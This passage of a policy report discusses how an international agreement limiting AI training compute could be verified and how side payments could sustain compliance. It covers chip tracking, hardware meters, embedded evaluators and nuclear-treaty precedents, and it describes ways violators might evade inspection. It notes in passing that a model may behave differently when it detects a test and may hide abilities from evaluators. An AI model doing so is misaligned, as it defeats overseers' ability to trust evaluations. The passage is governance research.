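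| Cap | Chip-days needed | Chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of 44 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 320 | 0.0007% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3,200 | 0.007% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 0.07% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 million | 320,000 | 0.7% |

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could lose track of no more than about one chip in 137,000. With a cap of 10²⁷, as in two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, they could lose track of one in 137. A million missing chips would be far too many in either case. If someone gathered them in one place, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10²⁷ in 29 days. But the chips probably have many owners, and a thousand owners with a thousand chips each would threaten a high cap much less than one owner with a million.

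The share of chips that inspectors can tolerate losing track of also shrinks over time. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the tolerable number of missing chips falls to a third while the total stock more than triples, so the tolerable share falls to about a tenth each year. Limits on chip production and research would slow this decline, which is a reason to include them even in an agreement mainly about training.

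### Locating them

A registry shows only where chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald assess ways to check where they actually are that the American export-control agency could adopt within about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and costly. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. After the real servers had left for China, the alleged scheme involved filling a facility with nonworking replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. Verifying the chips' identity cryptographically is a stronger but slower test.

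Inspectors could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. Removing a few chips would add little work for a data center, which already replaces chips that fail. At one American supercomputing center, about 0.45% of the advanced AI chips failed each year.

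If a share f of the chips is missing, inspectors need to request about 3/f chips for a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, which would be about 4.4 million of the 44 million chips. If 32,000 of those were missing, a sample of about 410 would probably be enough. If only 320 were missing, inspectors would have to request about 41,000. Random checks are therefore practical for a cap of 10²⁶ but extremely laborious for one of 10²⁴.

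A cheaper method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

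The method works only on chips that are switched on and connected to a network. An owner might also manipulate the delays or compromise one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it as a constant first check and send inspectors when a chip stops replying or its replies look suspicious.

These methods come from export enforcement, where the United States sets the terms for its customers. An agreement between equals would need servers and collection points that neither side controlled alone. It would also require American companies to accept much more inspection than Chinese companies, because 72% of the compute is in the United States.

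### Establishing what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues propose six *layers* of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could make all four checks by itself if it worked fully.

| Layer | What it would catch | What it depends on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that the owner misdescribed or left out | Chips that resist tampering, from makers both sides trust | Basic versions exist, but secure ones need years of work |
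| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices that both sides have examined, and readable traffic | Needs research, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips that work harder or longer than the declarations explain | Good predictions of normal power use, and trusted computers for reruns | Needs research and large-scale installation |
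| Whistleblower programs | Anything an insider knows and reports | Safe contact with staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Accomplices who lie badly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Traces in communications, computers or human contacts | Capable spy agencies, but no cooperation from the other side | Already in use |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of how the chips are used. With *secure boot*, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could record everything the chip runs and sign the record. *Confidential computing* lets one party run a test on another's secret model and learn only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. A stricter measure would make chips stop working without regular approval.

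Existing chips aren't secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Locks also let whoever controls them disable a rival's data centers, so several parties would have to approve any use of the locks.

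Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because inspectors could add them to existing chips. A tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. But to capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign hardware right next to the chips, and the data would have to be unencrypted or the key shared. Both sides would also have to trust whatever analyzes the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this trust problem.

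Sensors would show whether a data center used more power than its declared work needed, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work to see whether the results match. Suppose a company divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50. If inspectors rerun 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of including a false one while using only 6% of the original compute. But a company might forge results that pass the test without doing the work. Researchers have proposed further tests for such forgeries, but no complete solution exists.

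Power readings are also imprecise, which matters more at large sites. If inspectors can estimate the work of a 100,000-chip data center only to within 5%, the error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The IAEA has the same difficulty with large plutonium plants. Baker and colleagues think sensors and taps suit the early years of an agreement, when small violations matter less.

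The two sides could protect secrets by building small computing centers that both guard. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, and the inspected side would control everything that leaves the building, including people and radio signals. A company could then submit its model and code for testing, and the inspectors would learn little more than whether it passed. If this worked, inspectors could check compliance without seeing the secrets, as they did at Votkinsk by measuring missile stages.

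Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power readings are usable now. Software that recognizes AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Meters that count a chip's operations still need research, and there are three main designs:

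- Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip could each stop working when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but all of them would be physically exposed.
- A separate guard processor could monitor the chip from inside a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but everything depends on one device.
- Manufacturers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgment, the easiest for an adversary to defeat, because the counters exist to help engineers find faults.

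Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. By then, chip production might no longer be concentrated in so few companies. Ansari also argues that hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, would be enough against a hostile state, and that tamper-proof hardware is the wrong goal.

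Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, employees and the ability to turn chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once chips are in a few monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than establishing what it is computing. The better methods would mainly allow more chips to stay on.

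### How the layers support one another

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 94%. If 20 know, it is about 18%. A violator can therefore lower the risk of exposure by confining the violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched employees.

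Technical safeguards make a violation harder to keep secret. Someone who wants to defeat a chip's security features may need engineers to find a weakness, technicians to alter the equipment and managers to approve the work, and any of them could talk. Whistleblowers can also tell inspectors which logs or servers to examine. An employee's accusation might be hard to prove on its own, but inspectors could compare it with power readings.

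The six layers aren't fully independent, though. All three that rely on people are weak against a state with good counterintelligence. Taps and sensors work only in data centers that inspectors know about. If a hidden site uses older, unregistered chips, those chips may have no locks that can disable them and no reliable ownership records. Inspectors would then depend mostly on informants and intelligence agencies, so only one or two of the six layers may work there.

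AI may also reduce the number of accomplices a violator needs. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator would still need some people, such as those who build data centers and lead organizations, but a project staffed mostly by AI systems would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. AI could help inspectors too. An AI auditor could examine secret code and devise new tests as it went, and the parties could erase its memory afterward.

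### Searching for undeclared data centers

The size of a hidden data center largely determines whether anyone can find it from outside. One with 10,000 H100s needs 10 megawatts or slightly more and large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where cooling towers would look out of place. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with nothing unusual on the outside.

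One researcher's automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Chips are also becoming harder to find as they become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year.

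Whether this is enough again depends on the cap. Ten thousand chips need about 290 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, so satellites and power records could give useful warning of a violation. But 80 chips, which fit easily in a container, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. Verifying a low cap therefore depends much more on knowing where every chip went after it left the factory.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state could disguise a site, supply its power separately or spread the chips among many places. Baker and colleagues think chip records and whistleblowers could still expose a dispersed project, because the state has to get the chips from somewhere and people have to install them.

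### Checking research that needs few chips

Many improvements in AI methods begin with small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. The computation totaled around 10²¹ FLOP or less, which eight of these chips can complete in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

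The problem is more manageable because researchers eventually need more compute to test their methods, which often work in small experiments but fail in large ones. It also helps that few people can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher expects that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

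Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which, such as restrictions on the spread of AI methods, do more to prevent violations than to detect them. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most promising against secret projects, and both are available now. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US program that pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

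International search warrants could follow, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but none has ever done so. The IAEA has also made little use of its special inspections.

Scher favors automated checks for declared organizations. Software could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Similar software could monitor requests to AI models, in case people use a permitted model for forbidden research. Inspectors would still need to know that these checks had covered everything and that nobody had tricked the software.

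Reviewing the methods used in large training runs seems especially useful. Suppose a secret laboratory uses a few hidden chips to discover a better training method. To get the full benefit, it would probably want to use the method in a large data center, where inspectors reviewing the code would notice that the method was new. The laboratory could still use the method on hidden chips, but it would gain less.

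Hidden data centers are also the hardest problem for research limits, and Scher expects AI to make them a bigger one. A secret project now needs both expert researchers and chips. Once AI models can do most of the research, it will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Research bans would be easier to verify if they took effect before AI could do the work by itself.

Employee monitoring, interviews and searches would also give governments tools they could use to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A cap enforced mainly through chips wouldn't carry this risk.

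### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The nearest precedent is probably the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that evaluators examine how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models pursue the intended goals. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

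Tests of a finished model alone would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also can't show what controls surround it inside the company, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Like a country's declarations to the IAEA, a company's claims could all be true and still omit a project, so evaluators need the freedom to investigate matters the company hasn't raised.

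Evaluators also need independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Access is another problem. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

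Even independent evaluators might not reassure another country. Beijing would have little reason to believe the findings of an American expert invited in by an American company, so a treaty would need evaluators that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues mention one compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. But a foreign evaluator with an employee's access could learn a company's most valuable methods, which makes this form of inspection more intrusive than counting chips.

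### Gaps that engineering cannot close

Engineers could solve many of these problems with more money and time. They can make chips more secure, design better taps, build jointly guarded computing centers and test them against skilled attackers. They can also reduce, but not eliminate, the error in power readings. None of this requires a scientific revolution, but much of the work had hardly begun when Baker and colleagues surveyed it in 2025.

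Evaluators can show that a model is able to design a dangerous virus by getting it to do so in a test, but they can't prove that a model lacks that ability. If it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions, tools and amount of computing time. Someone else might succeed with a better prompt or a little more training. Evaluators can't try every possibility, and Scher says that nobody can currently set an upper bound on what a model can do. More thorough tests make a hidden ability less likely but can't rule it out, particularly if the model can recognize a test.

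Similar limits apply to other negative claims, such as that no copy of a deleted model survives. Even perfect verification cannot show that the parties chose the right rule. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below its limit, and the resulting model might still be dangerous.

For this reason it is better to base an agreement on facts that inspectors can establish, such as the amount of compute in a training run or whether a data center is switched off. Capability tests can still trigger an investigation, for example if a company's models suddenly improve while its declared compute and methods stay the same.

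Scher suggests a similar approach to models already in use. Inspectors can't identify every dangerous model, so chips could be limited to running models on an approved list. Reviewers would still have to judge what each model could do, but only once, before it was widely used. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

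## Paying parties to refrain

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is complying, but they can't make the rival want to comply. A side payment can persuade a party to join an agreement, give it a reason to keep complying, or compensate it for a loss that the agreement causes. These uses call for different amounts and schedules, and a payment that persuades a party to join may do nothing to keep it complying afterward.

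### What a payment changes in the model

In the monthly payoffs used earlier, a party gets 3 when both sides refrain, 5 when it alone races and 1 when both race. Suppose the other side adds a payment s each month and stops it on discovering a violation. A party that keeps the deal now gets 3 + s every month. A cheater gets 5 + s for L months, the detection lag, and 1 a month after that. With δ as the monthly discount factor, keeping the deal is at least as good when

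δᴸ ≥ 2/(4 + s).

With δ = 0.97 and s = 2, the longest tolerable lag rises from 22 months to 36. The payment works only because a cheater loses it. If the payer paid the full sum at the start, cheaters and compliers would receive the same amount, and the limit would stay at 22 months.

A sum paid at the start can still persuade a reluctant party to sign. Let x be what a party gains each month from its own racing, minus the danger it sees (b − d in the earlier notation). A party with x = 3 is in a deadlock, because it gets 4 a month if everyone races and only 3 if everyone refrains. A payment of 1 a month, or about 33 all at once, makes it just willing to join. But the condition for compliance is now

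δᴸ ≥ (2 + x)/(4 + s),

and with s = 1 the right-hand side equals 1, so this party would cheat if discovery took any time at all. If discovery takes a year, it needs about 3.2 a month. A negotiator who offers only enough for a signature will get a partner that cheats as soon as it can.

The payer also has to benefit. A government with the payoffs in the original table would have no reason to pay 2 a month, since that would leave it with 1, the same as in a race, but a more worried government would. In an earlier example, two governments each gained 1 a month from their own racing, but one put the danger at 4 and the other at 0. The worried one gets −2 a month in a race, so it could pay 2 and still be 3 better off. The unworried one would then tolerate a lag of 22 months instead of 9. Disagreement about the danger therefore makes a trade possible, though it also makes an agreement harder to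 enforce. But the prospect of being paid gives every government a reason to seem less worried than it is.

### Civilian technology and the protection of allies

Article IV of the NPT commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. It sets no amounts, and the governments and companies that own the technology decide what to supply. They have supplied reactors, fuel and training, and the IAEA runs its own technical aid program.

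For a long time, the promise of civilian nuclear assistance was a weak reason to join the treaty, because countries could get much of that help without joining. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the United States began requiring customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities only in 1978, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. The group's 2008 exemption for India weakened the incentive again.

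The technology did become a better incentive to keep complying. By 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group. A government caught building a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations, much as the cheater in the model loses s.

Protection by an ally works in a similar way, but South Korea's case shows how much it depends on the protected country's confidence. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea, whose government soon began a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials then warned that the program endangered both the alliance and American support for South Korea's power reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and in 1976 it gave up its purchase of a French reprocessing plant, which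 would have separated plutonium from used fuel. The United States kept its promise of protection and South Korea gave up the program, but the United States has had to keep reassuring its ally. In 2023, when South Korean politicians were again discussing nuclear weapons, the United States offered closer consultation on its nuclear planning, and South Korea restated its commitment to the treaty.

### Four bargains with individual countries

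**North Korea.** The Soviet Union agreed in 1985 to help North Korea build a power reactor, and North Korea joined the NPT that December. Construction never began. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium program in return for two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The two governments would also move toward normal relations. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion.

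The oil arrived, but often late because Congress was slow to fund it. The reactors fell years behind schedule. Miller recounts that an American-led consortium began building one in 2002 and halted work the following year. Relations hardly improved. In return, the United States got an eight-year freeze on plutonium production, with inspectors present throughout. But North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and after the United States confronted it in October 2002, the oil stopped and the deal collapsed.

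The oil was a well-designed payment because it came in regular installments, the payers could stop it, and it was of little use for making bombs. The reactors were a large reward that would come only after a long wait, so for years North Korea had little to lose by hedging. The bargain also set an awkward example by rewarding a government that had broken its safeguards agreement, while countries that had kept theirs got no such offer.

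When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations, and the United States would provide at least $175 million toward the cost of disarmament. In the first step, which was to take ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

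Ukraine also wanted security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators called these promises "assurances" because they did not want to commit troops. Russia broke the promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The payers had delivered the fuel and money as Ukraine handed over its warheads, but Ukraine had to rely on the security promises after the last warhead was gone.

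In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. It received Libya's centrifuge equipment and bomb designs, and valuable evidence about the Khan network that had sold them. Libya had been far from a working bomb, so it gave up less than the publicity suggested.

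In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Nobody had promised to protect him from a rebellion, so the payers arguably kept their side of the bargain. But North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

The 2015 nuclear deal offered Iran relief from sanctions on oil, banking and trade, along with access to frozen assets abroad. American officials thought Iran could use about $50 billion of those assets. Iran had to act first. By January 2016 it had shipped out about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The sanctions relief then took effect and oil exports recovered, but many Western banks stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions.

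The United States, the paying party, defected first. It left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

### Why recipients doubt the payer

Payers have a temptation of their own. Suppose the worried government from the earlier example pays 2 a month, and the recipient would need R months to resume racing if the payments stopped. If the payer stops, it gets the full 3 a month until the recipient is racing again, and −2 a month after that. It does better to keep paying only if

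5δᴿ ≥ 2.

At δ = 0.97 this means R can be at most 30 months. A recipient that has dismantled so much that restarting would take longer has lost its main leverage over the payer. Ukraine and Libya were both in that position. This is a problem for anyone designing an agreement, because a long restart time also makes the agreement safer for everyone else.

Iran kept enough centrifuges to resume enrichment fairly quickly, but the United States still reimposed sanctions. The new administration valued the agreement less than its predecessor had, because it believed that pressure would produce a better deal. Neither the Agreed Framework nor the Iran deal was a Senate-ratified treaty, which made both easier to abandon. Ratification would have helped only somewhat, because most arms control treaties let a party withdraw on a few months' notice.

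Negotiators can reduce the risk that one side fails to deliver by matching each installment to a step that the recipient takes at the same time, as when Russia supplied reactor fuel while Ukraine handed over warheads. This works well for a finite job such as removing warheads. It doesn't suit an open-ended promise not to train large AI models, because no final step completes the promise and the payments have to continue for as long as the restraint does.

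Another remedy is to give a third party control of the payment. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes a wave of proposals to guarantee supplies of reactor fuel so that countries would not need their own enrichment plants. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which it can supply members in good standing whose normal deliveries have failed. No single supplier can close the reserve over an unrelated dispute. A payer can arrange something similar with money by depositing several years of payments with a neutral institution, which releases them when inspectors confirm compliance.

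Sanctions relief may also become a weaker incentive, since a government that can live with sanctions won't give up much to have them lifted. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, written with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that sanctions will lose force as countries find ways around them and American financial dominance declines.

### When the payment supplies the means of defection

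*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) is the best-known argument that civilian nuclear aid spreads nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds.

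Iran is an example. From 1957 to 1979, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States gave Iran, then its ally, a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells" (shielded rooms where technicians can separate plutonium). It did so partly to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's oil pricing. The 1979 revolution ended that influence, but Iran kept the equipment, and between 1988 and 1992 it secretly practiced separating plutonium with material irradiated in the reactor.

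*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines the IAEA's technical aid, which is available to more countries than any other kind. It found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding is serious for the NPT because such aid is part of what members get for giving up the bomb.

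Several researchers dispute this. Miller compared countries with and without power reactors between 1954 and 2000. A country with a working reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, to 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for those without. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors had 40% higher odds of starting a program, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Industrial capacity, by comparison, multiplied the odds about sevenfold. Miller acknowledges that weapons programs are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

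Miller argues that although reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, they also attract intelligence agencies' attention and give suppliers something to cut off, and that these political effects roughly cancel the technical one.

Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, questions the assumption that recipients absorb all the help suppliers give them. Yugoslavia received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe when suppliers imposed few controls. Its scientists made contacts abroad, which made it easier for them to object to the government's plans or leave the country, and the program collapsed. Hymans also reports that Bleek's statistical models don't support Fuhrmann, and that in some of the models, countries that received aid were less likely to get the bomb. Bleek suspected that a missing variable had produced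 this odd result.

All of these studies have to separate the effect of aid from a country's existing capabilities, and the available measures of those capabilities are poor. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that one widely used index ranked Trinidad and Tobago closer to a nuclear weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Selection is also a problem, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian aid first.

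Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, while Miller counted reactors that a country was building or running. More than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started a reactor. Training and research equipment increase a recipient's capabilities and leave the supplier with little to withdraw, whereas a power reactor needs foreign fuel for decades. Fuhrmann would not accept this as a full explanation, because he found that power-related agreements also raise the risk. Still, it seems sensible to reward restraint with benefits that depend on continued supply.

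There is wider agreement about the most dangerous technology, enrichment and reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann recommends that suppliers require customers to do without them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that suppliers stop selling such technology to countries that didn't already have it, but couldn't get consensus, and the Obama administration relied instead on conditions in individual agreements. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest of these conditions, giving up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. It now runs four South Korean-built reactors on imported fuel.

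### "Chips for Peace" and what its members would receive

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a package of AI regulation, benefit sharing and supply controls. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered nuclear technology for peaceful use. The countries that profit most from AI would have to share the benefits, partly to compensate other members for the burden of regulation. Recipients could choose among benefits that might include cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

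The threat of expulsion makes this the kind of continuing payment that helps in the model. The threat works because access to AI models is excludable. Members can deny it to outsiders, who would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

Expulsion would hurt a country less if it could get similar technology elsewhere. O'Keefe expects competing Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. Anyone can already download open-weight models that are some months behind the best closed ones, so for many purposes an expelled country would lose only those months of progress. Benefit sharing would be a much stronger incentive if the agreement also restricted the release of powerful open models, but this restriction would be a further sacrifice for the countries that benefit sharing is meant to attract.

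The scheme would also mostly pay countries that have no frontier developer. Those payments could still be worthwhile, since they would give these countries a reason not to become havens for forbidden projects and would address some of the complaints about a two-tier regime, but they wouldn't give the United States or China a reason to stop. O'Keefe thinks the plan would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips and stayed out of it.

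O'Keefe warns that a badly designed benefit could let a country leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and model weights. The possible payments differ greatly in this respect:

| Payment | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it shorten the recipient's breakout time? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Slightly, unless the model can do AI research or the recipient trains its own model on the answers |
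| Computing time in a monitored data center abroad | Yes, immediately | Little, if inspectors can tell running a model from training one |
| Chips, or permission to buy them | Only future deliveries | Yes, substantially |
| Model weights | No | Yes, and the recipient can copy them |
| Yearly cash or lower tariffs | Only future payments | Only indirectly |
| A promise of military protection | Yes, even when the recipient most needs it | No |

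Ten thousand H100 chips would be a modest gift for a national AI program, but at 40% of their maximum speed they could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

In the model, a payment that helps a cheater gain a decisive lead can defeat its own purpose. Suppose a cheater has a 5% chance of gaining that lead in each undetected month. Without a payment, the tolerable detection lag is 8 months. A payment of 2 a month raises it to 18 months, provided the payer stops paying on discovery even if the cheater has won. But if the payment consists of chips that raise the monthly chance to 10%, the limit is 13 months. If the chips raise the chance to 20%, the limit is 8 months, the same as without a payment.

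Some American policy proposals would trade AI technology, though their aim is to preserve an American lead rather than to secure restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with countries that lean toward neither Washington nor Beijing. CNAS (2025) proposes promoting access to useful AI applications so that fewer countries want frontier computing capacity. This approach resembles supplying reactor fuel so that a country doesn't build an enrichment plant, and it would suit a restraint agreement better than exporting chips would.

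Relaxing American chip controls is the obvious offer to make to China but also close to the worst, because it would add directly to breakout capacity and the United States could not recall chips it had already sold. Remote locks would solve this in principle, but Beijing would hardly welcome chips that Washington could switch off. The offer may also be worth less than American negotiators assume, because Chinese firms are ordering few of the permitted chips. Lower tariffs or access to other markets would be safer. A laggard might also accept a share in the leader's discoveries in fields such as medicine, an arrangement similar to what Stafford and Trager studied.

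Security promises are harder to adapt. The United States and China can't defend each other from attacks they might launch themselves, although each could promise not to sabotage the other's permitted data centers. Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits that could attract other countries to their proposed coalition. A smaller country that gave up advanced AI might well want protection from countries that hadn't. Given what happened to Ukraine after the Budapest Memorandum, it would probably want more than a written assurance, such as defensive systems installed on its territory before it gave anything up.

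### Who would compensate companies and investors

Governments owned the nuclear weapons programs they gave up, so negotiators rarely had to consider losses to shareholders. If governments restricted AI development, much of the loss would fall on private companies and their investors. A government that adopted a plan like the MIRI draft would have to decide how much of that loss to cover.

Full compensation is unaffordable. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, largely because investors expected it to build better models. If a cap halved that value, compensating the shareholders of this one company would cost more than $480 billion, about a hundred times the estimated price of North Korea's two reactors. Buying all the world's AI chips would cost about $1.3 trillion, at $30,000 for each of about 44 million H100-equivalents, though newer chips provide the same computing power for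 less.

The actual losses would be smaller and very uneven. Under a training cap, companies could keep selling the models they already have and would save the cost of training new ones. The leading companies might become more profitable for a while, because no newcomer could lawfully overtake them. The biggest losers would be chipmakers, lenders who had financed data centers for future training runs, and companies that had expected to catch up.

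Governments don't always owe compensation for such losses. American courts rarely order it when a general safety rule makes a business less valuable. Germany offers a precedent for partial payment. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered its nuclear power stations to close earlier than planned, and its constitutional court later ruled that the owners were owed compensation for some losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. That was affordable because it covered specific investments and lost output, not potential earnings from reactors not yet built.

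An AI agreement could follow the same principle by repaying owners part of what they spent on facilities that the new rules made useless. Governments could fund some of this with a levy on companies whose existing models the cap protected from competition. They could also rent idle data centers for medical research or safety testing, giving the owners an income they would lose if they broke the rules.

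Any promise of compensation needs a cutoff date in the past. If investors expected governments to buy out every data center standing on the day an agreement took effect, they would have good reason to finance more during the negotiations.

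## Deterring and answering defection

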